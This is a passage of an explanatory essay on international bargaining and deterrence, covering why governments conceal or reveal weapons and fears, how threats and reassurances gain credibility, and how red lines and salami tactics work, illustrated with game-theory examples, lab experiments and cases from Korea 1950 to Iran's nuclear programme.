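The same reasoning may explain why states keep some defensive alliances secret, even though a secret alliance cannot deter an enemy. A public one would warn the enemy to arm or seek allies. Slantchev also suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage because open debate makes a leader's resolve hard to hide. In Slantchev's model, where the modest demand is free of risk, this openness leaves irresolute leaders with worse terms and forces resolute ones to run a higher risk of war for the same terms.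 Many scholars instead count openness as a strength because it makes threats credible.

### China's warning in 1950

Slantchev built the model to explain a puzzle from the Korean War. By the end of September 1950, US-led United Nations forces had routed the North Korean army. President Truman's administration had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel, where the North Korean invasion had begun, or to continue north and unify the country. The administration was mainly unsure whether China would intervene.

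Shortly after midnight on 3 October, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel but would not object to South Korean troops doing so. China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, and India passed the message on. Officials in Washington distrusted Panikkar, whom they thought too sympathetic to Beijing, and American troops crossed the parallel within days.

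The warning also lacked the support the Americans would have expected from a government that meant it. China had not moved significant forces into Korea, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilized its economy. It had made no direct statement to the United Nations, and it had not intervened right after General MacArthur's landing at Inchon, when doing so made the most military sense.

On 19 October the main Chinese force began secretly crossing the Yalu River into North Korea. Its soldiers had to hide themselves, their animals and their equipment during the day. A unit that had to march in daylight was to stand still if an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who disobeyed. In late November MacArthur's command estimated that its force of over 440,000 faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops, but there were more than 300,000. MacArthur launched an offensive on 24 November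 to finish the war by Christmas, and a mass Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

The economist Thomas Schelling found it hard to explain why China hid its troops' entry into Korea. If China wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, it could have sent a large force early and in plain view, and the Americans might have been content to stop. Slantchev argues that an open deployment would have been disastrous if it failed to deter them, because American aircraft could have destroyed the Chinese columns before they reached the front, and Washington could have sent more troops. MacArthur had assured Truman that there would be "the greatest slaughter" if the Chinese tried to intervene. China's demand was also modest, since it would have let South Korean troops occupy the North.

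Because of the timing, the model can explain only part of the story. Zhou gave his warning more than two weeks before the main force crossed the Yalu, and American troops were already north of the parallel when it crossed. The distrusted messenger and the lack of visible preparation are enough to explain why Washington dismissed the warning in early October. Slantchev's argument better explains why China gave no stronger warning later, when it had an army in place that would have made one convincing.

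Slantchev concedes that by the time Mao had decided to intervene, only open Soviet support might have deterred the United States, and that war may have been unavoidable by November. Historians also disagree about what China wanted. Richard Ned Lebow argues that the Chinese threat was credible and that Washington wrongly dismissed it. Slantchev cites Chen Jian, who holds the opposite view that Chinese leaders were eager to fight. If Chen is right, Schelling's puzzle disappears, because leaders who wanted a war had no reason to deter one. Slantchev rejects both views.

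### When governments show their secret weapons

Governments sometimes reveal a secret military capability because a weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. The risk is that a rival who understands the weapon may find a way to counter it. Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* (2020) that this holds better for crises and wars than for long peacetime rivalries, in which a government can gain politically from an impressive capability for years before it has to use it, if it ever does.

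The choice between revealing and concealing a capability probably depends on how unique it is and how well the rival is likely to respond. If a government has other ways of doing the same thing, it loses less when the rival learns of one. If the rival is slow or would have to spend a lot on a countermeasure, the capability keeps its value for longer. So a government should conceal a unique capability that the rival could cheaply defeat, and it can reveal one that it could replace and that the rival would struggle to counter.

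In their 2017 essay, Green and Long treat CANOPY WING and the American response to the Soviet downing of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983 as opposite extremes. The United States kept CANOPY WING secret because it offered a large advantage in a war and the Soviet Union could have countered it easily. In 1983, the Reagan administration released recordings of Soviet air defence communications to show that the Soviet government was lying about how its forces had shot down the airliner. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique. Changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and its air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

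The main case in *Conceal or Reveal* is the American effort during the Cold War to find and track Soviet missile submarines. Green and Long conclude that it confirms their predictions, though a single long case leaves room for other explanations. The effort was never wholly secret. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to infer that the submarines were targets. The United States was more secretive about how well it could find them. Early Soviet submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast because their missiles had a short range. As missile ranges grew and Western tracking improved, the Soviet navy kept its submarines nearer home, where ships and land-based aircraft could protect them.

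Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that governments need not choose between concealing and revealing a weapon, since they can let a rival know what it does and hide how it works. Holmes adds that total secrecy can also hurt military performance, because forces that never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. The 2017 essay also describes a case of partial disclosure. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still saw no evidence of a Soviet system for countering the aircraft.

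A government may also reveal a weapon to waste its rival's money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes revelations that lead a competitor to spend on defences against something it only partly understands. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* also describes governments revealing a capability in a crisis instead of using force, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

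In all these cases, governments are choosing whether to show a strength. Disclosing a weak point has no deterrent benefit to offset the risk, although a government can limit the damage if it can repair the weakness before a rival can exploit it.

### Negotiations in which disclosure did no harm

Experiments with ordinary negotiations seem to support the opposite conclusion. Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, ran two experiments. In the first, both members of a pair told each other about their interests, or both asked about the other's. In the second, Thompson told only one member to provide or seek information and gave the other no instructions about communicating. Even one-sided disclosure raised the pair's joint gains, and disclosing did not make people earn less than their opponents.

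The gains come from trading one issue against another. Suppose two negotiators have to settle two issues. The first is worth 80 points to one negotiator and 20 to the other, and the second is worth 20 and 80. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points. If each says which issue matters more and they trade, each gets 80, and neither has revealed a reservation point.

A rival can still take advantage of knowing your priorities. A negotiator who learns that the first issue matters most to the other side can pretend to care about it too, and keep a quarter of it. The honest negotiator then gets 60, which is still better than an even split, but the dishonest one gets 85 and so takes most of the gain. In *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (1999), Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues found in two experiments that revealing preferences put negotiators at a disadvantage. Experienced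 negotiators beat naive ones by a wide margin, particularly when the incentives were large and the task was mostly about dividing a fixed amount. People's motives also affect how much they disclose. *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (1997) found that cooperative pairs exchanged information on the way to a settlement, while individualistic pairs shared little.

*Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (Moore, 2004) found that negotiators do better when they reveal their final deadlines. They usually hide them, and deadlines do look like a clearer case of weakness. *Tik tok tactics*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, uses the sale of a home to explain why revealing them helps. The buyer faced worse mortgage terms after a certain date. If the talks ran past it, the buyer might have had to look for somewhere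 cheaper, and the seller would have lost a keen customer. A final deadline therefore limits both sides, but if only one of them knows about it, only that side hurries to make concessions.

*Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reported that, in a follow-up experiment, disclosure helped even negotiators with poor alternatives to a deal. Moore noted in 2024 that his co-author, Francesca Gino, had run that study and collected and analysed the data. Harvard has since revoked Gino's tenure after finding research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The follow-up therefore adds little to the 2004 result.

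Expressing worry can also win concessions. *Supplication and appeasement in conflict and negotiation* (van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead, 2006) reports an experiment in which 84 students at the University of Amsterdam each played the seller of a consignment of mobile phones. They bargained over price, warranty and service contract for up to six rounds. Players earned lottery tickets with their points for a prize of 50 euros, but only those who reached a deal entered the draw. The buyer was a computer program that made the same offers to everyone. After three rounds, it also sent some sellers messages such as "This worries me quite a lot".

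By the last round, sellers demanded 422 points from a worried buyer, 435 from a disappointed one, and 492 from one that expressed no emotion. The figure for worry alone is rough, because each group had only about fifteen players and Van Kleef and his co-authors tested worry and disappointment together against the unemotional buyer. Sellers demanded more, 573 points, from a buyer that expressed guilt at not having conceded more. They seem to have expected a guilty buyer to make amends.

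Two further experiments show that the effect of such messages depends on trust, though both tested disappointment, not worry. In one, with 154 students, people who scored low on a questionnaire about trusting others demanded about the same from a disappointed buyer as from a guilty one. In the other, with 94 students, sellers who were told the buyer was cooperative ended up demanding 393 from a disappointed buyer and 472 from an unemotional one. Sellers who were told the buyer was competitive, whose position is much more like that of rival governments, demanded between 439 and 449 whatever the buyer expressed.

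Another reason to doubt that diplomats would react like the trusting sellers is that they would probably feel less guilt. In experiments by Gert-Jan Lelieveld and colleagues (2013), summarized by the British Psychological Society, people who expressed disappointment got better offers because the listener felt guilty. People feel less guilt towards members of a rival group and when they are bargaining on behalf of others to whom they have obligations. Both conditions usually apply when one government negotiates with another.

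### What a sale has that a border dispute lacks

A phone seller who failed to reach a deal lost a place in a lottery. The seller could not take the buyer's money by force, so could not use knowledge of the buyer's worries in an attack. When governments dispute a border, either can fight if the talks fail, and each will fight better if it knows where the other is weak. The possibility of force also changes the effect of revealing a deadline. If a government says it can keep its army mobilized only until the harvest, a rival that already holds the disputed land can wait, because running out of time hurts only the government that must demobilize.

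The experimenters also enforced the deals by awarding points for whatever the players had agreed, so a seller who got a high price could not use the money to reopen the bargain. Between governments, land and bases can shift the balance of power, as the mountain pass does in the earlier example, and no outside authority can reliably stop a stronger government from demanding new terms.

Finally, the negotiators in Thompson's experiments could gain by trading one issue for another, but two governments that both want the same valley can only divide it unless they can add other matters to the talks. A government that then says it cares more about a naval base than about fishing rights may get a better trade, as Thompson's negotiators did, but it also tells its rival which of the two to threaten.

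## Why would a rival believe a stated fear?

A government that admits a fear despite these dangers still has to convince its rival that the fear is real, which is hard because an aggressor would claim the same fear. In 1939 Stalin would have asked for the islands and said he needed them to protect Leningrad whether he feared for the city or wanted all of Finland.

A rival learns something from a statement only if a dishonest government has less reason to make it than an honest one. Political scientists have suggested several things that might deter a dishonest government, but not all of them apply to a statement of fear.

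### Words that may provoke the listener

In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The reply stated a fear and implied a threat. Germany gave it privately, so no public would have punished the government for going back on it. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) recounts that Russia believed it anyway. The Tsar was openly disturbed for days, and a Russian diplomat named Kartsov wrote that Russia gave up the idea of declaring war on Austria because of Bismarck's warning.

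Trager's explanation is that both governments knew Germany's answer was risky. Even a hint of a threat could push Russia into an alliance with France, which Germany had defeated six years earlier. Germany would hardly have run that risk unless Austria mattered a great deal to it.

In Trager's model, one state (the threatener) can tell another (the target) that it will fight if the target takes some step. The target then decides whether to take the step and whether to prepare for war, for instance by arming or finding allies. After that, either side may attack. Making the threat does not by itself leave the threatener worse off. But if the target believes the threat, it may prepare for war, and once prepared it may attack even if the threatener was bluffing and would like to back down. A state that cares little about the issue would rather lose it than take that risk, so it makes no threat.

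Trager works through an example in which the target initially sees a 14 per cent chance that the threatener would fight over the issue.

| | After a threat | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | 46 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Target's estimate that the threatener would fight | 31 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Target backs down | 66 per cent | Never |
| Target prepares and attacks | 34 per cent | Never |

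The target is right to take the threat seriously, even though most threateners are bluffing. A threat is more informative when the target looks ready to fight, because fewer bluffers will then risk making one.

Trager reports that in his simulations talk can lower the chance of war from 14 per cent to 4 per cent. But in the example, if threats come 46 per cent of the time and 34 per cent of targets respond by attacking, war breaks out in about 16 per cent of cases, slightly more than without talk. The 4 per cent figure seems to leave out wars that a prepared target starts against a bluffer. The model better supports the claim that talk alone can inform a rival than the claim that it prevents war.

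The risk that makes threats believable also keeps some states from making threats they would carry out. Trager's example is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. If Israel had threatened to bomb the reactor unless Iraq stopped building it, Iraq would probably have readied its air defences instead of complying. A state in this position does better by looking uninterested and attacking without warning, much as Slantchev's strong challenger asks for little. Sometimes the target would have given way if it had known an attack was coming, but the attacker cannot tell this beforehand. Trager calls the result a "diplomatically avoidable war". Such a war is most likely when the attacker thinks the target is very determined and the target thinks the attacker is not.

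This explains why a rival would believe unwelcome words, such as Germany's warning about Austria. "We arm only because we fear you" is partly unwelcome too, since it tells the rival that the speaker sees it as an enemy, and the rival has reason to believe that part. It has less reason to believe the word "only", because an aggressor would want the rival to accept it and relax as much as a frightened government would.

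A government can also reveal how much it cares by how much it asks for. The main example in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager 2013) is from February 1991, when Iraq had offered to leave Kuwait City in four days and the rest of Kuwait in 21. The United States insisted on two days for the city and seven for the rest, which would have forced Iraq to abandon much of its equipment. This meant giving up a compromise that Iraq was much more likely to accept, so Iraq could infer that the faster timetable mattered to Washington.

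The inference works only if a larger demand is less likely to succeed and the side making it gives up a compromise it would have valued. In Fearon's game, one side makes a final offer and keeps all the gains from avoiding war, so a compromise is worth no more to the other side than fighting. Trager adds that a government that offers a compromise may lead its rival to think it would accept even less. The government may still make the offer if it thinks the rival would refuse a larger demand.

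### A reputation for honesty

A government that expects to deal with the same rival again may tell the truth to protect its reputation for honesty. According to Trager's summary of Anne Sartori's argument, states avoid bluffing in private because they fear getting caught. Suppose a lie would gain a government 20 points today, with an even chance that its rival finds out. If a lost reputation would make it lose 10 points in each of the next five disputes, the expected loss from lying is 25 points, so the government tells the truth. With only three disputes ahead, the expected loss is 15 points, so it lies.

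*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) describes two relevant studies. Sartori examined militarized disputes between 1816 and 1993 and found that diplomacy could change a rival's mind only if the speaker had already done much to establish its credibility by using force. Her evidence is therefore less encouraging than her theory about what words alone can do. Rachel Croson and colleagues found that people who lied in repeated bargaining games did better at first, but their partners punished them later.

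Trager accepts that reputation matters in diplomacy but doubts that it explains 1876. Germany's answer was so noncommittal that Germany could have stayed out of a war without being shown to have lied, and its leaders worried about what Russia would do if it believed them.

Concern for reputation also deters some lies better than others. If a government says it will fight over a border and then does not, others can see that it was bluffing. A false claim to be afraid is much harder to expose. The rival would have to remove the supposed cause of the fear and see whether the government stopped arming, which is risky if the claim is false.

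### Do people believe free threats?

Tingley and Walter tested threats in an experiment designed to exclude reputation for honesty. Each defender faced eight entrants in turn. An entrant could challenge or stay out, and a challenged defender could fight or give way. One defender in three was "strong" and earned more by fighting. The others were "weak" and earned 160 by giving way but 70 by fighting. Entrants did not know which kind they faced, but they could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges.

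After five repetitions of this game, the experimenters changed one rule. Defenders now had to tell each entrant privately whether they would fight. Later entrants never saw these messages, so a defender could break its word without harming its reputation for honesty. In theory, every defender should then threaten to fight, and every entrant should ignore the threat.

Defenders made threats 91 per cent of the time, but entrants still took them seriously at first. In the first round, 83 per cent of entrants challenged when there were no messages, compared with 38 per cent after a threat. In the second round, among entrants facing a defender nobody had yet challenged, the rate was 100 per cent without messages and 52 per cent after a threat. After that the threats stopped working, probably because entrants could judge defenders by what they had done.

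The threats also affected the people who made them. Weak defenders fought about 16 percentage points more often in the first round when they could send messages, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The comparisons rest on 16 entrants and 16 defenders, all students. Everyone played without messages first, so practice could have contributed to the results, though Tingley and Walter saw little change in entrants' behaviour over those earlier rounds. They suggest that some players did not fully understand the game, and that defenders who made threats showed that they understood it. Players may also dislike lying, or like keeping their word. All three explanations depend on people differing in ways the theory ignores. Tingley and Walter strongly suspect that leaders differ in skill as much as the students did, but they have no evidence about leaders. Earlier experiments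 in which players had opposed interests mostly found that free messages had little effect or a temporary one.

### When a liar does not know what to say

An aggressor that wants to seem friendly has to know what its rival would regard as friendly. Haynes and Yoder point out in *Offsetting Uncertainty* that this is often unclear. Governments may disagree about which rules should govern trade, or which ideology a movement should follow, without knowing each other's real preferences. A government that hides its aims to please a rival may therefore give up what it wants and still fail to please.

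Suppose a government prefers policy X and gains 10 by pursuing it openly. It gains another 15 if its rival concludes that they want the same thing. If the rival is equally likely to favour X or Y, pursuing X brings the government 17.5 on average and pretending to favour Y brings 7.5, so it does better to be honest. But if the government is 90 per cent sure that the rival favours Y, honesty brings 11.5 and pretence 13.5, so it pretends. It is honest as long as it is less than about 83 per cent sure.

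The rival's own secrecy therefore makes the government's behaviour more informative. Haynes and Yoder use the Sino-Soviet split as their case and think the argument also applies to US-China relations.

*Mutual uncertainty and credible reassurance* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested the idea in a laboratory. When players were unsure what the other would count as cooperation, senders revealed their true preferences more and receivers judged them more accurately. But the receivers were no more confident in their judgements. They responded sensibly to better evidence without realizing it was better, and a government in that position might keep paying for precautions it no longer needed.

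This reasoning helps little with the simplest fears. Every government knows its rival wants to hear "we will not attack you", so an aggressor knows to say it. A government's stated fear is more believable when the government also takes a position its rival might or might not welcome, for example by naming which of several security arrangements would remove the fear.

Speaking to two listeners at once can have a similar effect. *Power Shifts, Multiple Audiences and Credible Reassurance* considers a rising state that wants to keep other states from combining against it, and shows that if two of those states want sufficiently different things, a public statement that pleases one will alarm the other. The rising state's words are more credible when they favour the weaker listener, since a state that was only looking for protection would have more reason to please the stronger one.

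### Backing words with acts

The usual answer to an aggressor's false claims is to ask for a costly signal. A government that says it acts only out of fear can cut its military spending, buy weapons useful mainly for defence, pass up an easy chance to expand, or join an institution that restricts it. These steps would hurt an aggressor more because they interfere with its plans. A public promise can work the same way. A leader who repeatedly tells voters that the country has no claims on its neighbour would find it embarrassing to invade, and only a leader who plans to invade has to worry much about that embarrassment.

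Shuhei Kurizaki shows that private threats are sometimes better than public ones because they let the other side give way without losing face.

Reassuring a rival by taking a risk has a further difficulty. An aggressor will copy a gesture that risks little in order to exploit its rival later, but a frightened government will not dare to make one that risks a lot. Scholars known as offensive realists think that a gesture between these extremes rarely works, so states have to assume the worst about each other. Andrew Kydd has argued mathematically that there is always one that works between two states that want only security, however little they trust each other at first.

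Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's argument. Two players choose twice whether to cooperate or defect. In the second round, a benign player earns $1 if both cooperate and 67 cents for defecting against a partner who cooperates. A hostile player earns 67 cents if both cooperate and $1 for defecting against a partner who cooperates. Either type earns 33 cents if both players defect and nothing for cooperating when the other defects. The first round uses the same payoffs multiplied by a factor that the experimenters varied, so its stakes can be much lower than the second round's, or higher.

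Suppose a player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its partner is benign. Suppose also that each side treats a partner who cooperates in the first round as benign and one who defects as hostile. These are the average earnings over both rounds.

| Top payoff in first round | Benign player cooperates first | Benign player defects first | Hostile player cooperates first | Hostile player defects first |
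|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.62 | $0.42 | $0.60 | $0.44 |
| $1.00 | $0.89 | $0.78 | $0.78 | $0.89 |
| $3.00 | $1.56 | $1.67 | $1.22 | $2.00 |

When the first round is worth 20 cents, hostile players also cooperate, so cooperating doesn't show that a player is benign. At $3, even benign players defect. Only benign players cooperate when the first round is worth between about 67 cents and $2. With less trust, this range is lower but still exists, which is the basis of Kydd's claim that a small enough first step will always work.

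Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, in 18 sessions that produced 8,046 observations. They varied the chance that a player was benign (one-third, one-half or two-thirds) and the top first-round payoff (from 20 cents to $2). After the first round, each player could earn 50 cents by correctly guessing their partner's type.

The results supported much of Kydd's theory. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, and players trusted a cooperative partner more when the stakes had been higher. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

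But players cooperated much less than Kydd's theory predicts. The theory implies that initial distrust should not stop two benign players from cooperating. Yet when the initial chance of meeting a benign partner was one in three, such pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at moderate stakes. This shortfall counts more heavily against the theory because Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation.

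Entrants in Tingley and Walter's game believed threats that cost nothing to make, which in theory they should have ignored, while players in Yoder and Haynes's game were too wary of reassurance that had cost the sender something. The games differ too much to compare directly, but the contrast may arise because believing a threat only requires caution, while believing a reassurance means taking a risk. If governments behave in the same way, they will find it easier to convince a rival that they would fight than that they are merely afraid.

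A statement of fear can still help a rival interpret what the speaker does next. Michael Joseph, in his dissertation *Explaining Peace in a Complex and Uncertain World*, argues that rising powers explain why they want something as well as how much they want, and that declining powers judge later behaviour against that explanation. A government that says it fears invasion across one border gives its rival a reason for suspicion if it then sends troops somewhere else. Joseph had 93 foreign policy experts assess an imaginary emerging threat, varying what the country's diplomats said and where its forces intervened. The experts trusted the country when its interventions matched its diplomats' words and distrusted it when they did not.

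Joseph later repeated the approach with hundreds of intelligence analysts and other national security professionals, according to *The Origins of Great Power Rivalries* (2026), a notice of his book from CISAC, a Stanford research centre. The participants weighed diplomacy together with a country's history and its incentives to deceive. Archival research is needed to learn how officials judged such statements in real crises.

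### When belief makes war more likely

Joseph also argues that a rival may become more dangerous if it believes you. His 2021 paper, *A Little Bit of Cheap Talk Is a Dangerous Thing*, makes a version of this argument about disputes over several issues, where governments differ in which issue they care about most. A government has good reason to be honest about its priority, because naming the wrong issue would win it concessions it does not want. Joseph finds that such talk leads to more efficient bargains but also encourages rivals to make riskier offers.

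An example shows how both can happen. A and B are in dispute over a port and a province. B cares mainly about one of them, but A does not know which. A can leave things as they are or propose a trade that favours B on one issue and A on the other. The trade can be generous or hard, and B fights if it rejects a proposal. There is an 80% chance that B is flexible and a 20% chance that it is unyielding. A is equally likely to be bold or cautious, and B can't tell which.

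| Outcome | A gets | Flexible B gets | Unyielding B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Generous trade on the issue B cares about | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Hard trade on the issue B cares about | 75 | 45 | 25 |
| War | 0 if bold, −60 if cautious | 20 | 35 |

B would rather fight than accept a trade built around the wrong issue, so if B says nothing, any proposal has at least an even chance of starting a war. Even a bold A can expect no more than 30 from a proposal, so it makes none and there is no war.

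Now B says that it cares mainly about the port, and A believes it. A cautious A offers the generous trade, and B accepts. Four in five Bs will accept the hard trade, so a bold A can expect 60 from it and only 55 from the generous one. A bold A therefore proposes the hard trade, and an unyielding B fights, so the chance of war has risen from zero to 10 per cent.

It made sense for B to speak, because on average a flexible B gets 52.5 and an unyielding B gets 47.5, while either would have had 40 by keeping quiet. A learned what to offer from B's honest statement, but not how far it could push. B cannot avoid the hard offer by adding that it is unyielding, because a flexible B would say so too.

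*Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* starts from a similar point, with one side not knowing what policy the other wants, but its conclusion is more hopeful. Talk before bargaining can bring peace and make agreements efficient. The conclusions may differ because of what remains uncertain after the talk. In the example, if A knew that every B was flexible, even the hard trade would be accepted and B's statement would do no harm.

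Joseph's argument has some indirect support from real conflicts. Tingley and Walter describe a study of civil wars in which Clayton Thyne found that negotiations were more likely to fail if one side had made hostile statements that required no sacrifice. Thyne thought this was partly because the parties then made excessive demands. But he studied hostile messages, and angrier opponents may talk more harshly and settle less often. A direct test would compare similar disputes in which governments did and did not reveal what they cared about most.

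## Does stating a red line deter a rival, or show it how far it can go?

In Joseph's example, B could say which issue it cared about but had no believable way of saying how far A could push. A government that draws a red line tries to communicate that limit by naming something the rival might do and saying it will respond with force. *Crossing the Red Line* explains that such a statement separates compliance from non-compliance, so the rival learns which acts will bring punishment and can infer which will not. Thomas Schelling thought that every threat also needs an assurance that compliance won't be punished. A guard who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" must convince the intruder that stopping will save him, because an intruder who expects a bullet anyway has no reason to stop. But an ambitious rival may treat that assurance as permission to do anything short of the red line.

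### What a government reveals and what it stakes

Suppose A is taking something worth 100 from B piece by piece. A war would be worth 40 to B, so B will let A take up to 60 before fighting. A thinks B's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80, and a war would be worth 20 to A. A does best by taking 50, which gives it a three-in-four chance of keeping the 50 and a one-in-four chance of war, for an average of 42.5. Taking 40 or 60 would average only 40.

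| What B does | What A takes | What B ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Reveals its true limit of 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Draws a line at 45 and would lose 15 by not enforcing it | 45 | 55 |
| Draws a line at 45 and would lose 10 by not enforcing it | 50 | 40 |

In the last two rows, A knows B's true limit and how much B would lose by going back on its word.

If B states its true limit, A pushes it to that limit. B does better to draw the line short of its limit and stake its reputation on it. If A then crossed the line by taking 46, backing down would leave B with 54 minus 15 in lost reputation, or 39. B would rather fight, since war is worth 40 to it. A stake of 10 is too small, because B would prefer backing down to fighting until A had taken 50. A therefore crosses the line, and B loses reputation as well as territory.

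If B's limit had been 45, its silence would have led to war, because A would have taken 50. Stating its true limit would have prevented the war, but A would have kept the whole benefit of avoiding it, since B would have been left with 55, the same as fighting was worth to it.

A red line can bind the government that states it. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. When American aircraft photographed missiles there in October, he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care, but that after such a warning it would be riskier to do nothing. The warning had also come too late to deter the Soviet leadership, which had decided that spring to send the missiles.

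### Lines that both sides can see

Schelling argued that some limits hold better than others because both sides can recognize them without discussion. Two armies can avoid poison gas altogether much more easily than they can agree on how much is acceptable. A river, an old border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons works similarly. Each side can see the limit and knows that the other sees it too, and there is no obvious place to stop beyond it.

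Without such a landmark, a rival can advance by small steps. Schelling compared this to a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long his parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes Schelling's description of an intrusion that begins "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction". It defines salami tactics as repeated small faits accomplis, changes one side makes without asking, which the other must then accept or try to undo.

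No single step is worth a fight to the victim. Suppose each slice is worth 3 to B, and B would lose 10 by fighting to reverse the first one and prevent any more. B will let the first slice go unless it expects at least three more. A therefore has reason to say that this slice is the last, or that somebody else took it. In 1810 American settlers rebelled against Spanish rule in West Florida and declared a republic, and the United States annexed it within weeks. *Salami Tactics* covers two cases, the American acquisition of Florida and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine.

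Since 1918, however, states have seldom taken land from the same neighbour repeatedly in peacetime. The exceptions include Germany in the 1930s, India and China around 1960, and the governments that have occupied reefs in the Spratly Islands. Most states that seize a small piece of territory do not go on to take the rest.

### Four ways round a line

Daniel Altman (2015) argues in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that scholars pay too much attention to whether a threat is believable. In his account, a rival may believe a threat and still look for a way to gain something without triggering it. He identifies four weaknesses in red lines that make this easy. A line can be arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish it from points on either side. It can be imprecise, so nobody is sure which acts would cross it. It can be incomplete, leaving another route to the same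 gain, or unverifiable, so the government that drew it can't tell when the rival has crossed it.

Efforts to stop countries building nuclear weapons have run into all four. In 1968 American officials asked Israel what it meant by its assurance that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count, and Israel went on to acquire weapons without breaking its assurance as it understood it. Governments have not found a precise term to replace "introduce". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), nuclear analysts do not agree on what a country would have to do to reach the "nuclear threshold", the stage just short of having a weapon.

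India exploited an incomplete limit in 1974 by testing a nuclear device and calling it a peaceful explosion. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) saw a similar gap in American policy towards Iran, because singling out uranium enrichment above 90 per cent gave the impression that the Obama administration would tolerate other work on a bomb, such as designing a warhead.

In September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew his own red line on a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations, saying Iran must not finish enriching enough uranium to 20 per cent for a weapon. Israeli officials put the amount at roughly 240 kilograms. Iran kept turning some of this uranium into reactor fuel material, and its stock stayed below the line, so Netanyahu could say that Iran had respected it. Meanwhile, Iran installed thousands more centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to cross the line.

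A nuclear test would be a much clearer line, because other governments can detect one and can't easily mistake it for something else. But a country can build a bomb without testing it, as South Africa did, so a government that waits for a test may act too late. A ban on assembling weapons would apply earlier but is very hard to check. Decades later, researchers still disagree about whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan were pursuing weapons or only exploring the idea. Proposals for red lines on AI face the same difficulty.

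Some red lines have worked. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and both complied. The line was clear because a reprocessing plant is hard to confuse with anything else. Both governments also depended on American protection, so the United States could punish them without a war. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that the search for tangible limits on Iran distracted too much from what Iran wanted. Whether a government respects a line or looks for a gap in it depends on how much it wants a bomb, however well the line is drawn.

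### Precise and vague lines

A government might try to avoid the search for gaps by staying vague. In the first example, B kept 50 because A had to guess B's limit and stopped short of it. If B had revealed its limit, it would have kept only 40. But the same vagueness leads to war when B's limit is 45.

Guzansky, who examined Israeli and American lines towards Iran and Syria, doubts that inflexible lines work well when circumstances change quickly. They let an adversary work out when the other side will act, and get round the restriction while technically respecting it. He thinks vaguer lines can also deter, as long as they are not bluffs. American officials used such language about Iran in 2021. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, report that President Biden promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon while he was in office, and that his envoy, Robert Malley, said the United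 States would not sit by if Iran got "too close for comfort". Iran could not calculate how much enrichment those words allowed, but it could decide that they allowed a great deal.

Baliga and Sjöström (2008) analyse a related kind of ambiguity, in which a small country hides whether it is armed. The effect of ambiguity about either weapons or limits depends on what the rival guesses. If the rival already expects the country to give way, or thinks it is heavily armed, a vague answer will not change its mind in a way that helps the country.

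A government can also state exactly what it will not accept but leave its response vague. The North Atlantic Treaty names an armed attack on a member in Europe or North America as the trigger, but commits each ally only to the action it "deems necessary". In September 1962, Kennedy named the missiles he would not accept in Cuba and said only that the gravest issues would arise if they appeared. This leaves a rival little room to claim that it misunderstood the demand. The government can still choose its response, so it is less likely to have to carry out a punishment that no longer makes sense. However, the rival may expect the mildest response.

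### How often states take land without asking

Altman tested his argument on territorial disputes. In a 2017 article, summarized in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), he counted 112 land seizures by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. In the same period, only 13 publicly declared threats persuaded a state to hand over land. His dissertation found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or an unclear stretch of border.

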